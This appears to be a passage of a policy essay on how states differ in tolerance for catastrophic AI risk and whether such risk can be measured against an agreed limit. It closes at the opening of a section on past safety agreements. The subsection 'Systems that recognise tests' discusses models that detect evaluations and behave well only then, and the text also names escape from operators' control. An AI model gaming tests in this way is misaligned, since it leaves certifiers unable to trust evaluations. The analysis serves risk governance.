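No government has published a figure for the catastrophic AI risk it would accept. Governments do publish some of the numbers that would go into one, such as the value they put on preventing a death and the rate at which they discount the future. These numbers, together with counts of computing power, opinion surveys and official statements, show roughly how far apart states are. Some gaps are smaller than they look because officials in different countries measure the same thing in different ways.

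### Who hosts the industry

Computing power is the easiest stake to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters and finds that the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The sample covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and China's true share could be higher because Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their clusters. AI developers are concentrated in the same two countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

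If the benefits of AI were divided among countries in proportion to computing power, and the losses from a catastrophe in proportion to population, the United States would get 75% of the benefits and about 4% of the losses. Countries other than the United States and China would get 10% of the benefits and about 79% of the losses. Relative to what they stood to lose, Americans would gain roughly 150 times as much as people in those other countries. If a 1% risk were acceptable for the United States under the break-even rule, the acceptable risk for the average person in those other countries would be about 1 in 15,000.

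That calculation probably exaggerates the gap, because people also benefit from technology they import. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that consumers got most of the rest. If AI followed the same pattern, a country with no developers could gain nearly as much per person as the United States. It might gain less if AI replaced its export industries, such as call centres, and the income went to owners abroad. A country that hosts developers would also keep any military advantage.

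An importer's benefits also depend on other countries' decisions. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days later Donald Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government that had hoped to host one would then have to rent capacity in the United States or look to China.

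China has made its own offer to these countries. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged them to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

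An importing state may therefore want strict limits on some activities and loose limits on others. It gets little revenue when a foreign company trains a dangerous system, so it has reason to support a low limit on that risk. But it might oppose a ban on releasing open weights, because once it has a copy of a model, no foreign government can take that copy away. Its vote on a single overall limit would show neither preference clearly.

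### Official values of life and of the future

The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. Britain's Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million. France has used €3 million (in 2010 prices), the figure a government commission recommended in 2013. China's ministries have no common official figure.

The American figure is about five times the British one, although average income in the United States is less than twice as high. Much of the difference comes from method. American officials rely on studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while the British figure is based on a 1990s survey that asked people what they would pay for greater safety. Spread over 40 years, Britain's £2 million is £50,000 a year, or roughly twice what the average Briton consumes. Using that figure in Jones's model, with AI growth of 10% a year,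 gives a break-even yearly risk of about 5%, against 1.7% with Jones's American figures. The British are probably not three times as willing as Americans to risk extinction.

Gaps between rich and poor countries are much larger in money terms. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017), estimated that the value of a statistical life averages $6.4 million in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones. They extrapolated from American data, assuming that the value rises roughly in proportion to income, and did not measure attitudes in each country.

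If that assumption is right, the money gap matters for some AI risks and not for others. A poor country will accept many more deaths among its citizens than a rich one in exchange for a fixed sum, such as a $10 billion investment. But when the choice is between faster growth and a risk of extinction, as in Jones's model, the gain and the loss are both smaller in proportion to the poor country's income, so the two countries accept the same risk. Two states could therefore agree on a limit for extinction risk but disagree on one for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

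Official discount rates also seem far apart. American guidance uses 3% and 7%. British guidance uses 3.5% for most purposes and 1.5% for effects on life and health. China's 2006 guidance for public projects sets 8% but permits 6% for projects with long-lasting benefits. The table shows how much preventing one death 50 years from now would count today if each rate stayed constant.

| Official rate | Weight of a death prevented in 50 years |
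|---|---|
| UK, life and health: 1.5% | 0.48 |
| US, lower rate: 3% | 0.23 |
| UK, standard rate: 3.5% | 0.18 |
| US, higher rate: 7% | 0.03 |
| China: 8% | 0.02 |

By these figures, Britain gives a future life more than 20 times as much weight as China does. But a high discount rate does not have to mean that a government cares little about the future. Economists often calculate the rate as

discount rate = impatience + (relative risk aversion × growth)

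With impatience at 1% and relative risk aversion at 1, a country that expects to grow by 7% a year should use a discount rate of 8%, and a country that expects 2% growth should use 3%. Both countries place the same value on future people, but the faster-growing one discounts future money more because its citizens will be richer and need the money less. China set its discount rate when its economy was growing by more than 10% a year.

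Official rates can also change with the government. The Biden administration cut the main American rate to 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 3% and 7% rates in 2025. At 2%, the weight in the table would be 0.37. A single election moved the American position by about as much as several of these countries differ from each other. Officials designed the rates for roads, dams and pollution rules, and no government has said it would use them to decide about human extinction.

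### What people and experts believe

Public attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

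Pew's survey did not include China, but in 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries, including China, whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed, as did 80% of Indonesians and 39% of Americans. Ipsos uses online panels and warns that its respondents in countries such as China are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. This bias might explain part of the 44-point gap between China and the United States, but probably not most of it.

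Neither survey measures beliefs about catastrophe. People can find a translation app useful and still fear an engineered epidemic, or worry about losing their jobs while thinking extinction impossible. The surveys are also a poor guide to policy. Americans are among the most worried people in Pew's survey, but their president described AI in November 2026 as "almost completely good".

Expert estimates of extinction risk differ even more than public attitudes, but the disagreement doesn't clearly follow national borders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

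*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament on the narrower question of extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The participants discussed the question for months and could earn money by persuading others, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged. This casts doubt on the idea that states could settle their differences simply by sharing evidence, although the participants had only arguments to share, and joint tests of an actual system might be more persuasive.

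Such a disagreement would change a decision only if the risk limit lay between the two estimates. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 3% risk is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and a 0.38% risk, about an eighth as large, is about 1 in 20,000. A planner using Jones's main figures would switch the AI on in both cases, because both yearly risks are far below 1.7%, while a regulator using Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million would refuse in both. If most of the danger came in the first few years after developers built a much more capable system, the yearly risks in that period would be higher, and more decisions might depend on which estimate was right.

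Governments seem to agree on which dangers to worry about. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies four that recur in official documents from several countries: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. The article also finds some agreement about which models to watch. South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use about 10^26 operations of training compute as a reference point, ten times the EU's figure.

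The article supports a proposed international compact but offers no evidence of how likely any government thinks the four dangers are. A ministry might list loss of control because it estimates the risk at 1 in 10, or because it estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 and wants to be thorough. The EU's lower compute threshold also does not show that Europe tolerates less risk, since it only determines which models officials examine.

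### Washington and Beijing

The American government says publicly that AI needs watching but that rules must not slow it down. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He then told a reporter that he was open to reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

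American safety measures reflect this position. GCSP's article describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

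China's statements sound more cautious. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He also said they should learn from each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which amounts to a complaint about American chip controls. He did not mention an acceptable level of risk.

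The United States and China had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During the visit they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each side then published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue", but both describe its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The difference in name matters little, but if the two sides understood "incident" differently, one might not report an event that the other expected to hear about.

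EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

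After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timetable. KJZZ called this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations.

This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared red line for AI since November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how firm the new agreement is. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control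 of AI in general but no military limits. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Europe, Britain and the importers

The European Union has gone furthest in turning concern into law, with binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This may reflect a low tolerance for risk, but Europe also has less to lose from strict rules when most of the companies they restrict are American or Chinese. Commercial stakes do seem to influence European positions. In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models through codes of conduct, and France and Germany each had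 a promising developer of such models. The final law kept binding duties, so those developers' interests did not decide the outcome.

Britain has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute instead of passing a law on frontier models. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China, India and the EU supported. Their reasons differed, so the refusals don't show that both countries have a high tolerance for risk. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain objected partly because the declaration did too little. Its government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

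GCSP's article argues that the central question for India and many countries in the Global South is who can use frontier models and on what terms. Some smaller states also want to become producers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a national AI company, G42, with its own framework for increasing scrutiny as models become more capable. If such a state succeeds, its stakes will become more like those of the United States, and an agreement that suited it as an importer may no longer suit it.

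### What lies behind a tolerant position

US resistance to strict limits could come from a belief that the risk is small, fear of China, or the value officials place on the gains from AI. Officials would give much the same speeches in each case, but they would behave differently.

| Main reason for resisting a limit | What the government should do if this is right |
|---|---|
| It believes the risk is small | Tighten its position after alarming tests or accidents, even if its rival does nothing |
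| It fears a rival | Accept a limit that verifiably binds the rival too, but refuse the same limit alone |
| It values the gains highly | Resist even a verified joint limit, unless others compensate it or the limit leaves most of the gains intact |

Trump's change of tone between September and November is most consistent with fear of a rival. He publicly rejected new guardrails, then welcomed them once Xi was going to share them, but still rejected rules from international bodies. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent likewise argued that American developers must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous, and that the American lead is the best defence.

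But other explanations fit too. KJZZ reports that a series of technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and the outages may have changed what officials believed about the risk. Voters from both parties also opposed unlimited data centre construction in the midterm elections, which gave Trump a political reason to sound more careful. And his remark about trillions of dollars suggests that he would reject a costly limit even if China accepted it. The guardrails will be better evidence once they have a text. Accepting a joint limit that delayed an American system would show that fear of China had been a large part of Trump's resistance, while accepting only rules that delayed nothing would leave all three explanations open.

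China's cautious statements are just as ambiguous. A country that is behind in a race gains when both sides slow down, whatever it thinks of the danger. Bessent claims that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seems to want joint risk management that preserves its technological advantage. Beijing might likewise want an arrangement that narrows that advantage. A better test of China's tolerance would be whether it supports a limit that hurts its own strategy, such as a ban on releasing the weights of models above a certain capability. Such a ban would weaken the open-source offer that Xi has made to developing countries. If China supported it anyway, its caution would be hard to explain as a way of holding back the leader.

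Spending might also reveal what officials believe. A government that called AI-assisted epidemics improbable while rapidly expanding its stocks of vaccines and protective equipment would probably be more worried than it sounded, unless it was preparing for natural epidemics. Its private risk assessments would be more direct evidence, but governments seldom share them with rivals.

Negotiators could also ask each government in confidence whether it would approve a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, whether it would approve one with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and whether its answers would change if every rival were bound by the same rule. If two governments gave the same answers but voted differently on an actual system, they would have to be disagreeing about its risk. But governments have a reason to bluff, because one that admitted it would accept a strict limit without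 compensation could no longer bargain for compensation.

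## Can the risk be measured well enough to compare it with a limit?

Suppose two governments agreed that no certified AI system may carry more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a million deaths. A certifier would have to decide whether a particular system meets that limit. Present methods can sometimes show that a system is far over a limit, but they cannot show that it is under one this strict, mainly because the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is too large.

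### How modellers build an estimate

A risk model begins with a scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each scenario into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model with enough knowledge to help an attacker, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper traces the steps between them without assigning probabilities, because its purpose is to find places where somebody could intervene.

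Comparing the risk with a numerical limit also requires the number of attempts, the chance that one succeeds and the harm done by a success. To get the chance of success, the modeller estimates how likely attackers are to complete each step once they have completed the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attack on a company's computer network. Its seven uncertain steps have chances of success ranging from 50% to 90%, so the whole attack has an 8.4% chance of succeeding. If attackers have several ways to complete a step, the modeller combines the chances of those ways before multiplying across steps. For example, two independent methods that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works.

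*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed possible sources for such probabilities. Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, but not how often people would use that ability to do harm. Records of past incidents seldom show how much AI contributed. Modellers fill the gaps through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists estimate each probability and say how unsure they are. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges to show how widely the results vary.

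Errors grow when modellers multiply the estimates for each step. If each of five estimates could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the product will usually be within a factor of about 12 of the truth. If the errors are all in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 243. That may well happen, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Most current risk models still treat such factors as independent.

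*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by some of the same researchers, proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors leading into it. Modellers can use them to represent related abilities and update the probabilities as test results arrive. However, they have to guess more numbers, because a factor with ten yes-or-no inputs needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

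Qualified experts are scarce, so some modellers have used language models in their place. This is cheap, but it makes the estimate depend on the same kind of technology the modellers are assessing.

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against actual floods. AI risk modellers have no comparable record of catastrophes, but they can test parts of a model. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI assistant helps a novice hacker. The result can correct the estimate for one step in the risk model, but it is little help in estimating how many novices would attempt a real attack.

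### The estimate for cybercrime

Cybercrime is the easiest major AI risk to estimate because it is already so common. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion of harm worldwide each year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take this estimate from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and data on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report their losses.

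The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. In one, criminals try 50,000 times a year to break into large companies and demand a ransom. Half of the attempts succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The paper assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. That adds 3,000 successful attacks, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds, AI adds $67.9 billion if the developer offers the model to the public.

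The table shows how the result changes with the baseline and the form of release.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
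| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Apart from the baseline total, these results rest mostly on illustrative assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten amounts to add up to $500 billion, and they warn against using the parameters for release decisions without independent validation.

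Some conclusions depend less on those assumptions than others. The paper compares the results with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law, though the law applies it to a single incident and the table shows yearly totals. Public access far exceeds $1 billion in every column. Even if the true baseline were only the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. Vetted access stays below $1 billion at the central baseline, but would pass it if vetting were about three times less effective than the authors assume. On this evidence, a certifier could more easily defend refusing public release than approving vetted release.

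The calculation also leaves out effects that could lower or raise the total. It assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The calculation also assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from AI. If their original 50,000 ransom attempts, too, succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the total would rise by $20 billion.

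The 60% comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six runs out of ten. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives an estimate of 8.4% for the same quantity, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the sevenfold gap as an open problem. Part of the gap may arise because experts supplied the step probabilities for a different kind of attack. The test meant to indicate danger has little influence on the estimate of total harm. Replacing 60% with 8.4% would reduce the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because Anterola and colleagues attribute most of the harm to simpler crimes such as phishing.

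### Biological weapons and automated research

The same method produces no number for biological weapons. Attackers have made almost no sophisticated attempts in modern times, so modellers cannot observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Experts can only guess how a hypothetical group might fare. Anterola and colleagues conclude that better ways of eliciting these guesses could narrow their range but could not check them against events.

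Experiments have measured parts of the process. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams with access to language models produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's own trials of later models, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

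The trials measure written protocols, but much of the difficulty of a real attack lies in physical work and practical skill. While those obstacles remain, a model that explains very well could still add little to an attack's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and biological design software to reduce these obstacles, but nobody knows how quickly. This is a serious gap for an agreement on catastrophic risk, because an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than ordinary cybercrime.

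For AI systems that automate AI research, the paper proposes a limit on the pace of progress and does not try to estimate harm. A company would cross the limit if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 16 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview they gained 16 points in 134 days, which is 2.7 times as fast. To cross the limit, they would have had to gain about 30 points in that time.

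Two rival governments could check this calculation far more easily than an estimate of deaths. But the factor of five comes from commitments that companies had already made, and the paper does not connect it to any probability of catastrophe. A government that thinks doubling the pace would be dangerous has no reason to accept a factor of five. Regulators would also learn of the acceleration only after it had lasted three months.

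### What testing can rule out

When a model of the whole pathway is too uncertain, a certifier might hope to test the system directly and count failures. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

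A system that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If each automated trial takes an hour, three million trials would take about 125 days on 1,000 machines.

Published tests of dangerous abilities are far smaller. In the simulated network attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. Several earlier models failed all ten runs, and Anterola and colleagues list their success rates as below 5%. Ten runs are too few to establish that, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten about one time in nine.

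Even three million trials would not be enough to show that a system meets a yearly limit. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, and people hold a billion conversations a year with the system, any of which could start a catastrophe. The allowed rate is then one in 10¹⁵ per conversation. Showing by testing alone that the system meets this rate would take as many conversations as it has in three million years.

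Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by testing layers of protection separately. If a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail, 300 trials of each without a failure are enough to suggest that each fails at most once in 100 attempts, and that all three fail together at most once in a million. This takes 900 trials, whereas testing the combined system directly would take three million. The method works only if the safeguards fail independently, and an intelligent attacker would try to make them fail together.

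The trials must also resemble real use. A model succeeds more in the simulated attack when it can use more computation, by up to 59% when testers raise the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A certifier who tests with a small allowance could pass a model that a well-funded criminal could use effectively.

#### Systems that recognise tests

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI system may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. Developers have reported growing signs of this ability in recent models. Anterola and colleagues suggest test awareness as one possible explanation for Opus 4.6's weaker result in the biological trials.

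If a system behaved well whenever it recognised a test, clean results from those tests would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose it recognised 99% of three million trials. Only the other 30,000 would be informative, and the bound would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it recognised all of them, the certifier would learn nothing from the clean record. The certifier usually does not know the percentage, so the 3/n rule does not give a reliable bound.

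The trials that a system does not recognise as tests are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Testers can easily disguise a request to summarise a document, but they would find it hard to stage a convincing opportunity to take over a data centre. The system would therefore recognise tests most often in the situations that matter for catastrophic risk. More trials of the same kind would not correct this, so testers would need more realistic trials, records of how the system behaves in actual use, or evidence from inside the model about what produces its behaviour.

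### When the analysis itself is wrong

Any certificate relies on an argument that the tests were realistic, the scenarios covered the main dangers and the calculations were right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a reported probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

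Suppose a safety report puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A certifier thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and that, if it does, the risk is 1%. The possible flaw then adds 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. If the developer did more work and lowered its estimate to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are both 1 in 1,000. The total is then just over one in a million, still 100 times Russell's limit for extinction.

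A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and colleagues that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the background theory, the model built on it or the calculations. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

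AI safety arguments are weakest on theory, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict a system's behaviour from its training. If a certifier were 90% confident in the theory, 95% in the model and 99% in the calculations, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 15%. If a flaw meant a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be at least about 1 in 650.

If a risk estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be far higher than reported but only very slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

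How much the total risk rises depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, and suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was wrong. It treats that chance as the main part of an upper limit on the risk. The limit is correct, but it would be a poor estimate of the risk itself, because most errors in a proof that the Earth is safe do not mean that the Earth is in danger.

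For AI, estimating the risk if a safety report is wrong brings back the disagreement that testing was supposed to resolve. Suppose two states both see a 1 in 100 chance that a report is seriously flawed. One thinks advanced AI is usually harmless and puts the risk of catastrophe in that case at 1 in 1,000. The other thinks such systems are dangerous unless proven otherwise and puts it at 1 in 5. The first state's total is about 1 in 100,000 and the second's is about 1 in 500, so their estimates differ by a factor of 200 even though they could agree on everything in the report.

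A second argument can help if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a tenth of the first argument's flaws also affect the second, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. The collider physicists' arguments were close to independent, since one relied on theory and the other on the survival of the Moon. Two AI safety arguments are likely to have more in common, such as relying on the same developer's tests or on the assumption that the system behaves normally during them.

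### Making use of rough estimates

Governments still have reason to consider estimates of the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before its final launch in 1986 without data from large statistical trials. It argues that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

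A rough estimate can be enough to show that a system exceeds the limit. If the estimated risk is 1 in 100 and the limit is one in a million, the system would still fail even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high. Modellers cover only the scenarios they think of, so several participants in the workshop described current results as lower bounds. A credible lower bound above the limit is enough to refuse a system, but approving one requires a credible upper bound below the limit. If the limit is very strict, an agreement that relied on estimates could therefore justify refusing systems but hardly ever justify approving them.

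Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds. This avoids some of this trouble, because modellers would have to argue about the probabilities only once. But any error in the risk model would carry over into the threshold and affect every system the certifiers tested.

For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that does not rely on the estimate. It would require extra safeguards as soon as a model completes the simulated network attack once in a fixed number of runs with a fixed amount of computation. They chose this threshold because no model before 2026 had reached it. States could adopt the rule without agreeing on the harm from cybercrime. They would then know when a model had reached a new level of ability, but not whether they were willing to accept the resulting risk.

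Certifiers could also report a range instead of a single number, but the agreement would then have to state which part of the range counts. Suppose experts put a system's risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, with a middle estimate of 1 in 30,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The system passes on the middle estimate but fails on the upper one, so a cautious state and a bold one could agree on the range and still disagree about which estimate to use. An average can also be higher than negotiators expect. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 2,000, almost entirely because of the worse possibility.

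The workshop's participants favoured using several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. If the results agree, they deserve more confidence, unless the models rely on the same faulty test. If the results differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. The models may also identify the same safeguard as the one that reduces risk most, even when their estimates of the total risk differ. That would help certifiers choose conditions for a release, but it would not show whether the remaining risk was below the limit.

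### Assessors with something to gain

Outside review does not always remove a developer's incentive to produce low estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They list possible remedies, including pooled funding, auditors assigned in rotation from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The workshop's participants also thought that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it provides other services.

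An assessor can produce a low estimate without lying. If a risk model multiplies six uncertain factors and the assessor reduces each by 20%, every choice may look reasonable, but the estimate falls by about three-quarters. Leaving out an awkward scenario can reduce it further. A reviewer would not notice this from the total alone, but would have a better chance if they could see each assumption and the evidence for it.

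Jackson and colleagues discuss the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one possible model for an international assessor. The panel assesses research for governments and works by consensus. It combines many independent studies, but governments that wanted low estimates have been able to press for them. A similar body for AI would face pressure from states that host developers, especially if a high estimate could delay a system with military value.

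A rival state, by contrast, gains from exaggerating the risk if a high estimate can stop a competitor's release. The home state will expect this and may dismiss a real warning as sabotage. A low estimate from a rival would be more convincing, because the rival would be giving up a chance to delay its competitor. But the rival might also give a low estimate in the hope that its own next system will be treated as leniently.

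The rule for combining estimates can limit how much states gain by exaggerating. Suppose the home state reports a risk of 1 in 10 million and the rival reports 1 in 100. If the agreement takes the geometric average, the official risk is about 1 in 32,000, and either state can shift it by exaggerating more. If the agreement adds a neutral assessor and takes the middle of the three estimates, raising the highest or lowering the lowest doesn't change the result. The states would then compete over who counts as neutral, and they might try to influence that assessor.

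Giving assessors enough access is a harder problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that testing a system only from the outside can miss risks, and that assessors may need information about its training and inner workings. A developer's government would be reluctant to share this information with a rival, which could copy the methods or learn how to defeat the safeguards. A rival's assessors might also discover a vulnerability during a cyber test and keep it for their own use.

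Rivals may find it easier to agree on test results than on probabilities. Experts from both states could watch the same ten runs on neutral equipment and sign a statement that the model completed the attack in six of them. They could do this without trusting each other's estimates of how many criminals would use the model or how likely the tests were to have missed something. But whether the risk was within a strict limit would still depend on those estimates, and each government would have reason to suspect the other's.

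## How have states with different tolerances agreed on safety levels before?

Governments have signed safety agreements in several fields without first settling how much risk is acceptable. These agreements cover airliners from different countries flying in the same airspace, reactor fallout that can drift across borders, microbes on spacecraft that could ruin Mars for every country's scientists, and new diseases that can arrive in imports such as frozen fish. Some include a numerical standard, while others only lay down a procedure.

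### Civil aviation

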